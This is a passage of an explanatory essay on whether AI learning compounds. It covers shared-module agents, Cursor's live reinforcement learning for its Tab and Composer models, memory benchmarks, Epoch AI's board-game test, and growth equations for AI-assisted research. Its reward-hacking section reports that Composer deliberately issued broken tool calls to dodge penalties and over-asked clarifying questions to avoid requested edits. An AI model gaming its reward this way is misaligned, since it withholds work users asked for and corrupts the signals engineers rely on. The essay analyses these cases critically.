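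The two sides largely discuss different cases. Small changes that copies exchange often are easy to combine, and the doubts concern large changes that copies make separately over a long time. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested something in between with a method called DiLoCo. Eight groups of machines trained separately for hundreds of steps at a time before pooling their changes. The resulting language model was as good as one whose machines had pooled changes at every step, and its training needed 500 times less communication. In 2025, Google researchers reported that the method continued to work well as models grew.

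This is good evidence that copies can diverge for a while and still be useful to one another. But all eight groups were learning the same task, predicting text from one collection of web pages. Merging a copy that assists surgeons with one that gives tax advice could be much harder, so having copies report hourly to a central model looks like the safer design.

### A hundred and two agents

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) at the University of Southern California found a way for agents to pool different skills without merging them. In *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, they assembled 102 image-recognition tasks, such as naming flowers or types of room, with 5,033 categories and more than two million training images. Every agent had the same pretrained network, whose weights stayed frozen, and learned a task by training only a small add-on module. It then sent the module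 to all the other agents, along with information about what the task's images looked like. An agent that received an unfamiliar picture first guessed which task it belonged to and then used the matching module.

After sharing, every agent had all 102 skills. The best version classified 72.1% of test images correctly, averaged over the tasks. For comparison, the team trained single networks on the tasks one after another, using established methods for preventing forgetting. Even though the team told these networks which task each image belonged to, the best method reached 56.2% and one well-known method only 8.9%.

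Sharing also required little data, less than two megabytes per task. *AI That Teaches Other AI* (Hardesty, 2023) reports that with 102 agents learning one task each, the time fell by a factor of 101.5. Ge and colleagues calculated this speed-up rather than timing it. They counted arithmetic operations and assumed that sending one byte was equivalent to a thousand of them.

The near-perfect speed-up follows from the design. The agents share modules that never interact, so adding one cannot damage another, but the agents also do not combine what they know about flowers and rooms into anything new. Only the step that guesses which module to use has to deal with all the tasks together, and its accuracy fell from 100% with one task to 87% with 102. Laurent Itti, who led the work, told Hardesty that the system could grow to thousands or millions of tasks. But the straight line his team fitted to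 the falling accuracy reaches zero at 978 tasks, or at 800 for a version that needs fewer resources. Such a line is a crude guide, and a better guessing step might do much better, but the experiment provides no evidence that the system could handle millions of tasks.

A smaller test in the same paper is relevant to whether learning compounds. The team let an agent start a new task with modules that it or other agents had already learned for similar tasks. With only three training images per category, this raised accuracy from 30% to 43% at naming dishes and from 52% to 71% at recognising indoor scenes. With all the training images, each gain shrank to three percentage points. On a set of office and household products, reusing modules made no difference with three images per category and slightly reduced accuracy with five.

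Earlier learning sometimes sped up later learning, and the earlier learning could come from another agent. Compounding requires this effect, but the researchers had chosen pairs of similar tasks, such as two collections of food photographs. They did not test whether an agent with a hundred skills learned an unrelated one faster than a beginner.

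## A coding model retrained on its users every five hours

Those 102 agents learned from labelled pictures, so the right answer was always available. A model in commercial use has no such labels, so its developer has to judge from what customers do next whether it helped them. Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, has trained two of its models this way.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

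Cursor's Tab model predicts the next change a programmer will make. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. They added that most other companies trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples, and released a new model only every few months.

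Tab learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, each action earns a number called a reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

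Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when programmers would accept it more than a quarter of the time. The real reward also takes the size of the suggestion into account. GitHub had built its assistant, Copilot, to get as many suggestions accepted as possible, but the company's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple ones.

The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of typing (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), which means the model had mainly learned to withhold suggestions they would have rejected.

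### One cycle

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's model for larger jobs. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project at the user's request.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with copies of the current checkpoint. The editor records how users react, and Cursor converts the reactions into rewards. It then uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights and runs tests on the new checkpoint, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. If the new checkpoint is not significantly worse than the old one, Cursor releases it to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. The cycle takes about five hours.

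During those hours no copy learns by itself. All the copies keep the same weights, and one central model learns from the records of what they did. This resembles Millidge's proposal more than the gradient averaging Hinton describes, and it avoids having to merge copies whose weights have diverged. A correction a programmer at a bank makes in the morning can affect the model a game studio uses in the evening.

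### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor repeats the cycle so often because the training method works best on data from the version it is training. For Tab, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain relied on the policy gradient theorem, which in its usual form is

∇*J*(*θ*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*)]

Here *θ* is the model's weights and *J* is its average reward, so the left side is the direction to move the weights. On the right, *s* is the situation, such as the code on the screen, *a* is the model's action, *R* is the reward for that action, and *π* is the probability that the model would take it. For each recorded action, Cursor works out which change in the weights would make that action more likely, multiplies the change by the reward, and averages the results.

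The average, E, must be taken over actions that the model chooses with its current weights. After an update, the old records describe a model that is no longer in use. Suppose the old version responded to a certain kind of bug by rewriting the whole function nine times out of ten, while the new version changes a single line nine times out of ten. Most of the old records would be of rewrites. Engineers could correct for this by giving each one-line change a weight of nine and each rewrite a weight of one ninth, but the estimate would then depend heavily on a few records.

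Releasing a Tab checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Composer's cycle takes longer. Jackson and colleagues found user reactions so noisy that each update required a large batch, even with fresh data. The short cycle keeps the data fresh, but its length does not show how much the model learns from each update.

### What the test measured

Cursor checked the results with an A/B test, in which some users get one version of a product and others get another. For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues reported these changes:

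| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Model's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

The test is more convincing than a benchmark because the users were doing their own work. But the gains in quality are small. If users had kept 60% of the edits before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the figure to 61.4%. Users can also keep a bad edit because they haven't noticed a problem with it, such as a security flaw.

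Jackson and colleagues do not report margins of error, how many people took part, how long the test ran or how many rounds of training separated the two versions. The published figures also do not show whether Composer learned most of what it could from user reactions within a few days or kept improving for months.

Even one cycle uses a lot of experience. At 500 tokens a minute, the speed at which Steinhardt assumed people think, a person would need nearly four years without sleep to think through a billion tokens. The comparison is rough because many of Cursor's tokens are probably code and command output. Still, a programmer with four more years of practice would probably improve by more than 2%, which supports the earlier suspicion that models learn less than people do from the same amount of experience.

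### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's reward without making the model more useful, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued a broken command, so training penalized failed attempts but not broken commands. Composer began to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it would probably fail. For example, if success earned 1 and failure −1, a real attempt with a 30% chance of success would earn −0.4 on average, while a broken command would earn 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken commands and giving them a negative reward.

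In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. Composer could lose reward for a bad edit but not for asking the user a question, so it learned to ask for clarification instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions are useful because requests are often ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward function to stop it. They have not published the new formula.

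Both failures came about in the same way as Tab's success. Tab could earn a reward of zero by showing nothing, which Cursor wanted when a suggestion was likely to be wrong. Composer also learned to earn zero, but it did so by not doing work its users had asked for.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in simulated training, because real users object when a model does not do its job, so each hack becomes a bug report. This is partly right, but it depends on the complaints reaching the people or programs that set the rewards. In the first case, Cursor was discarding the examples that would have revealed the problem. The training loop did not correct itself in either case, and engineers had to repair the reward.

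The failures are also a mild example of Patel's worry about how a developer would keep every copy from inheriting a malicious tendency. Nobody planted these habits, but every copy of a checkpoint had them. Frequent updates can spread a bad habit, or its repair, to all users within hours.

### Whether each round speeds up the next

Cursor could not have created Composer from user reactions alone. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explained in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that people do not use a bad model, and a model without users gets no feedback. The company therefore first teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulated sessions. In a simulation the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and Cursor can train it by comparing the attempts. A live request allows only one attempt, so a poor result may mean that the model chose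 a poor method or that the task was hard. Cassano also called live training inefficient, because the chips sit idle for a long time between updates.

Successive versions of Composer have improved quickly. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists CursorBench scores of 38.0 for Composer 1, 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 61.3 for Composer 2. The team saw similar rises on two public benchmarks and described the gains as "compounding".

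The scores are not evidence that earlier learning sped up later learning, because Composer 2 was not built from Composer 1.5. Cursor started again from the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, which scored 36.0, and trained it further on code and in simulated sessions. The new model therefore did not inherit what users had taught Composer 1.5, which was stored in that model's weights. Cursor could reuse its recorded sessions and improved reward rules, but the new model had to learn from them afresh. The accumulated learning survived mainly as data and engineering knowledge, and much less as weights passed from one version to the next.

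Cursor again based Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's improvement to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in the newsletter The Batch, the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it did for Composer 2. Live feedback may also have helped, but these changes could account for a large improvement without it.

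To demonstrate compounding, Cursor would have to hold the number of users and chips constant and show that later rounds of live training improved the model more than earlier ones. There is reason to expect later rounds to improve it less, because a better model makes fewer mistakes, so a million sessions contain fewer corrections to learn from. Cursor has noticed a similar effect in simulated training. *Introducing Grok 4.5*, its July 2026 announcement of a later model, says that as models improve, "existing tasks stop teaching them anything new", and that the company had to design harder ones.

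The rounds may also get longer. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, users usually responded within an hour of an edit. Agents that work unattended on larger jobs may get a response only every few hours, or less often. Each response would be more informative, though, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work. Cassano was still trying to shorten the interval between updates, but expected to have to lengthen it again as Composer took on longer tasks.

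### Who supplies the experience and who owns the result

Other developers can copy the method more easily than they can find enough users to train a model on. Five weeks after Cursor released the new Tab model, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) described an outside team's reproduction. The team trained a small open model, and its score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, higher than that of a model from the same family more than twenty times its size. But the team did not have enough live users, so it used another AI model to grade the suggestions in place of programmers. GitHub has also used reinforcement learning on a Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit, and has released several major updates to it, but this does not show that GitHub retrains the model on live reactions every few hours.

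Cursor's model learns from programmers, many of whom pay for the service. They get a better tool, but the company owns the improved weights. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The deal valued Cursor's maker, Anysphere, at $60 billion, according to Ehsan (2026) in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. Ehsan writes that developers had liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between AI companies. On 30 November SpaceX renamed it Grok Build, after its own Grok models, though users can still choose models from other companies.

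By then, Cursor and SpaceX's AI arm had together trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of them records of how developers worked with agents. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop is still running. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributes the model's improvement to a larger base model and longer training on problems that take many hours, and does not mention live retraining.

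Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code may follow its own conventions. These versions would diverge, and Cursor would face the problem of merging them, which its single shared model avoids. With the shared model, a firm that cancels its subscription loses access to the model its programmers helped train, while its competitors can keep using it. The firm does keep its own code.

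## Two tests of whether AI agents learn from experience

Cursor retrained its model's weights every few hours, but most AI agents work with frozen weights. They can learn on the job only by keeping a record of what happened and rereading it. During a long task, the record is the conversation in the agent's context. When the context fills up, software replaces the older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. An agent can also write notes to a file, or store passages in a database and search it when a similar task comes up. In 2026 two groups of researchers measured how much agents improve this way.

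Notes have practical advantages over new training. People can read them and delete the bad ones, and any copy of the model can use them at once. They also don't change the weights that the developer tested before release. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning.

Separate weights for each customer would also be expensive to run, because chips work efficiently only when they process many requests with the same weights. In his August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that one large Chinese model needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its chips fully. A personal version with only one user might need over 100 times as much computing power per request.

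However, notes take up room in the context, the agent has to read them every time, and they can hold only what someone can put into words. Freezing the weights also does not guarantee that an agent keeps its skills. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tested agents as they received more and more tools, written instructions and specialist helpers, and some did worse on tasks they had already solved. The largest drop was 34.7%, after the number of helpers grew.

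### Why new training can erase old skills

Training the weights avoids the limits of notes but risks catastrophic forgetting. A model's skills share the same weights, so a change that improves one skill can ruin another.

Suppose a model has two weights. It answers question A by adding them and question B by giving the first one. The right answers are 2 for A and 3 for B. With both weights at 1, the model gets A right and B wrong. Training on B alone raises the first weight to 3, which changes the answer to A to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly, but the model will reach them only if its training continues to include A while it learns B.

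Researchers first saw this forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that larger language models forget more than smaller ones. Developers often deal with it by mixing old training examples with the new ones, which works but means paying to train on the old material again. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, much as the 102 image-recognition agents did with their modules. According to Transformer, this is good enough for small updates but not for large changes in what a model can do.

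Brains forget more gradually, partly because they have separate systems for fast and slow learning. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of cells that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Google researchers have tried similar divisions in AI models. Their Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a frozen main model. The memory network adjusts its own weights during use whenever an input differs from what it predicted. In Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, some of the model's weights change quickly to absorb new information, while others change slowly to preserve what the model has already learned.

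HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, beat standard models on several benchmarks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea was not new and was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He added that people still have to prepare the training data, and that when several parts of a model learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that the method would be enough.

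HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial models, and Google's benchmarks did not test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. The results are therefore good evidence that a small model can be made to forget less, but much weaker evidence that a large one could learn a job.

### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) designed *Continual Learning Bench* to separate what an agent learns during a test from what it could already do. They wrote six series of related problems: fixing bugs in one codebase, monitoring radio signals, estimating patients' survival from clinical studies, querying a database, playing poker against a single opponent and forecasting furniture sales. The shortest series has 12 sales forecasts and the longest has 120 hands of poker, according to Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, also titled *Continual Learning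 Bench*.

Each series contains regularities that the agent could not know in advance. In the database series, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

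Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice, once with its memory of earlier problems and once starting afresh on each problem. The difference is what it gained from experience. To compare different series, they divided that difference by the most the system could have gained:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 0.2 out of 1 without memory and 0.4 with it would have a gain of 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The best system's gain was about that large. The table gives the average gain over the six series for three models and several kinds of memory. Mem0 automatically stores memories and retrieves the most relevant ones. ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after every problem.

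| Model | Full history in context | Agent's own notepad | Other memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, ACE 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. However, Mem0 did as well as plain context, and Gemini did slightly better with a notepad, though that difference is within the margin of error. ACE was the most expensive system, at about $63 a run, compared with $18 for GPT-5.4 with its history in context.

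The leaderboard's figures from late November 2026 weaken the conclusion further. GPT-5.4 gained 22.4% with Mem0, 18.9% with plain context and 15.6% with a notepad. The notepad figure is twice the one in the paper. It seems safer to say that plain context is hard to beat. The leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems, none using a model newer than April's Claude Opus 4.7, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

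Sonnet with its full history improved most at radio monitoring and sales forecasting, and hardly at all at poker, bug fixing or the clinical studies. Radio monitoring rewards an agent for remembering transmitters that have gone silent, which requires little more than an accurate list. Sales forecasting scores rose by the third forecast and then levelled off. This looks more like picking up useful facts than getting steadily better at a job.

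Some systems also lost their gains when conditions changed. Asawa and colleagues looked at the first problem after each change, before the agent had any feedback on the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with plain context and ACE showed almost no benefit from earlier experience on that problem. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most but adapted more slowly afterwards. Writing a summary may help an agent keep general lessons that would otherwise be hard to find in a long history. It can also preserve mistakes, and agents often kept wrong early conclusions even after feedback contradicted them.

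Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some of the series, so nobody can yet say whether a 25% gain is poor or respectable. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes a model's weights.

### Epoch AI's board game

The research group Epoch AI does have human scores for its own test, which uses Earthborne Rangers, a board game played almost entirely with cards. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in the part that Epoch AI uses, which takes an experienced person two to four hours. Damage, which the game calls fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out, so a careless player has less time to do anything else.

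In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported the first results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 games, even though they could take notes and had been told that only the last fifth of their games would count. All three stayed far below an experienced player's score of 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue a round, which limited them to about 7.7 rounds a day. The experienced player took 0.6 points a round and got about 15 rounds a day, while random play got about 5.3.

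The agents also experimented too little. The choice among 32 basic types of deck can double the highest possible score, but some models used the same type in every practice game. A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more.

Epoch AI then recruited 15 people from its test designers' personal and professional networks and paid them $30 an hour, with bonuses for high scores. They played through a text interface much like the agents' and could practise for up to 60 hours. Some of the recruits had played the game before, and two dropped out. The highest human score so far is 21, the maximum.

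Epoch AI hired an auditing firm, Generality Labs, to review the original version of the test, and *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* summarises the findings. The auditors praised the game but thought that the arrangements for notes and compaction held the agents back. They found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. They suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether models would do this unprompted. That choice is reasonable, but it means the scores probably understate what agents could learn with more help.

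Epoch AI changed how it measures learning. It now takes an agent's better score from the last two of ten games and subtracts its better score from a separate run of only two games, in which the agent has to do its best immediately. An agent that completes 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it has a learning score of 3. At the time of the audit, the models' learning scores were around zero or negative.

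Scores depended on the timing of compaction, the step in which the software summarises an agent's history. When compaction happened earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, a difference of nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The timing of compaction could therefore affect the score as much as practice did.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then did far better than earlier models. It got perfect scores in more than half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's list of that researcher's work. The card lets players avoid much of the planning the test is supposed to measure, and Epoch AI banned it on 22 September. The best human player had used the same card. The ban makes sense for a test of general skill at the game, but in a business, a trick like this might be the most valuable kind of discovery, since one copy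 of the model could describe it to all the others in a sentence.

By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two. Other leading models completed two or three more. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Opus 5.5 is not on that list, perhaps because its gain came from a single setting.

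Comparing these gains with human learning is difficult because nobody can make a person forget the game and play again without practice. Epoch AI instead subtracts people's scores in their first two games from their scores in the last two. The recruits knew that the early games would not count, which may have made their improvement look larger, although Epoch AI found no sign that anyone had taken those games less seriously. Even so, the July conclusion that AI agents do not improve with practice no longer holds for the best models.

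Epoch AI tried runs of 18 games but stopped in September because the extra games made little difference. This is some evidence that the agents' learning does not compound. However, Epoch AI stopped before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and a model that learns little from ten games is unlikely to learn much from eighteen. Scores are also capped at 21 objectives, which would hide any acceleration near the maximum.

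*EdgeBench*, from the Seed team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, describes a similar levelling-off in much longer runs. Agents' scores followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time. On the upper part of such a curve, each halving of the remaining distance to the ceiling multiplies the elapsed time by the same factor. The speed of learning doubled about every three months from one generation of models to the next, but a single model did not keep speeding up as it gained experience.

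### The saxophone and the notebook

Patel thinks notes will never be enough for many jobs. In his August essay, he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. The first student tries, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next reads the notes, tries and adds to them. Patel argues that no student will play well on the first attempt, however long the line, because the skill has to build up in a player's brain. He expects the same to be true of much of what AI models will have to learn at work.

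Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had already argued the opposite in his newsletter, Interconnects, in reply to Patel's June 2025 essay. He called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He expected larger models with longer contexts and better access to a user's records to become indistinguishable from systems that learn continually. An AI model estimated that everything he had published in the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which some models' contexts could already hold, but hardly anyone was giving models that much information about their work. He also saw no reason for AI to learn the way people do, any more than an aircraft has to fly like a bird.

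The board game results now support Lambert's position more than they did in July, because the agents that improved did so through notes and summaries while their weights stayed frozen. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, also support it. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next. The second run also cost less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once leading models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

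Patel's students are also complete beginners, unlike an AI model. A better comparison for many office jobs would be an experienced saxophonist joining a new band, who mostly needs to know which songs it plays and in what key. Notes work well for that kind of information but help much less with a skill the model lacks. The models Epoch AI tested in July played far below expert level even with a guide to the game. Newer models take better notes, but that ability comes from training. Lambert himself accepts that models will have to learn some difficult work, such as new biological research, through training.

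The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of a job someone could write down as facts and procedures. Researchers could test this by giving one copy of a model notes on some experience, training another copy on the same experience, and comparing how well the two do new work. Neither Asawa and colleagues nor Epoch AI ran this test.

Lambert's answer is also more convincing for one agent than for a million. If a million copies each wrote a daily note of 100 tokens, they would produce 100 million tokens a day, while the longest contexts that Transformer describes hold one or two million. A search program could find the notes relevant to a particular task, but it might miss a pattern that appears only across thousands of notes. To use such patterns, the developer would have to train a model on the notes or use a system that reads and condenses them all.

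## AI models that help build their successors

A model that stops learning when it is released can still add to what later models know, because its work can go into training its successor. Developers use models to write training code, run experiments, produce training text and grade other models' answers. In August 2026 Anthropic was using two of its strongest models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

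A model can build on its predecessor without inheriting its weights. When Cursor built Composer 2 on a different base model, it carried over data and engineering knowledge. This is far slower than copying weights, but it lets the developer keep the methods that worked and drop the rest.

An AI researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) described an extreme version of AI models helping to build their successors. A company would organise many copies of a model into a bureaucracy that did better work than any single copy, assign it scientific problems, and train the next model to imitate the bureaucracy's output. Copies of the new model would form a better bureaucracy, and the company would repeat the process. This adds knowledge only if the company can tell good output from bad, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check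 and hard for a business strategy whose results take years to appear.

Better training text can produce large improvements. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tried, newer data cut the computing power needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newer collections drew on more web pages and filtered them better, so the experiment does not show that text written by AI would work as well.

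### A growth equation

Economists who study innovation often write the speed of discovery as

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the level of technology (AI capability, in this case), *R* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much adding researchers increases discovery. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers discover twice as much. If it is below 1, they discover less than twice as much, because they partly duplicate each other's work or queue for the same machines. The exponent *φ* measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old discoveries provide tools for making new ones, and negative if the easy discoveries come first.

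When people do the research, *R* grows slowly. When AI does it, *R* depends on *A*. The simplest assumption is that doubling *A* doubles the research labour, as it would if better software let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing *R* with *A* and dividing both sides by *A* gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*λ* + *φ* − 1)

A tenfold rise in *A* raises the growth rate by 58% if the exponent is 0.2 and lowers it by 37% if the exponent is −0.2. The sum *λ* + *φ* is the *p* of the first section, so *p* is 1.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Both cases count as compounding, with each year's gain larger than the last.

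The two values still lead to very different futures. At 0.2, the growth rate doubles whenever *A* rises 32-fold, and each 32-fold rise takes half as long as the one before. In the equation, *A* then becomes infinite in a finite time, so something the equation omits, such as the supply of chips, would limit growth first. At −0.2, *A* eventually grows roughly as the fifth power of time, which is fast but far from explosive.

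The American research figures in the section on Tasmania imply a *φ* of about −1.7 if *λ* is 1. With those values, a tenfold rise in *A* would cut the growth rate by 98%. This estimate of *φ* may not carry over to AI, but it shows that *φ* can be strongly negative.

### Experiments take time and chips

Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies in March 2024. It asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. Research labour would rise 900-fold, while the supply of chips for experiments kept growing at its recent rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were.

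Most of the researchers thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Extra labour could still help by designing experiments better, stopping hopeless ones early and catching subtle mistakes, including misguided research questions. It would help most with small experiments, where writing the code costs more than running it. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

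The interviews allow a rough estimate of *λ*. If 900 times the labour doubles the pace of progress, *λ* is about 0.10, and if it makes progress 20 times faster, *λ* is about 0.44. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a more optimistic formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. This formula gives a 42-fold speed-up in Forethought's scenario if the chips are unchanged.

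| Speed-up from 900 times the labour | Implied *λ* | Growth accelerates if *φ* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Forethought, low) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 20 (Forethought, high) | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 42 (Greenblatt's formula) | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Forethought's figures probably understate *λ* slightly, because progress compressed into fewer years would benefit from fewer years of growth in chips. Forethought also reached only five people, all through its own contacts, and thinks they represent researchers who expect fast progress. Even so, all three rows require past discoveries to help new ones considerably.

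The interviews give no value for *φ*, and *φ* is hard to measure because the number of chips has grown along with the number of discoveries. Some discoveries help little until a company trains a very large model. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. A company that credited the whole fourfold gain to research would give research too much credit, because part of the gain required more chips. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep this error small, and he asks them to publish data that would settle the matter.

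### Choosing better experiments

If chips are scarce, a researcher who picks informative experiments is more useful than one who only codes quickly. *TastyBench*, a project to measure this ability in language models, calls it research taste and describes it as a multiplier on computing power.

Greenblatt's formula suggests that software progress would be about 37% faster if a model chose experiments so well that a laboratory learned as much from one chip as it used to learn from two.

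In one test, models were worse than experienced researchers at judging which ideas were worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and scored them by how often they agreed with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. The test is only indirect evidence of research taste, because researchers can agree with one another and still be wrong about which proposal would succeed.

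### OpenAI's loss curve

If models are speeding up the development of their successors, newer generations should be improving faster than older ones did. OpenAI released unusual data on this in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well successive models predict text they have not seen.

The measure is called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means the model predicted the text better. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or about 0.77.

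GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

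OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the results, and in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one at the new rate.

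The timing fits the idea that AI agents had begun to speed up research, but OpenAI may just have been catching up. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI then applied a backlog of human ideas using chips it had been accumulating, the curve would bend sharply without any help from AI. This explanation is at least as good as a speedup from AI agents. If the steep fall continued well after OpenAI had used up the backlog, that would suggest AI agents were contributing.

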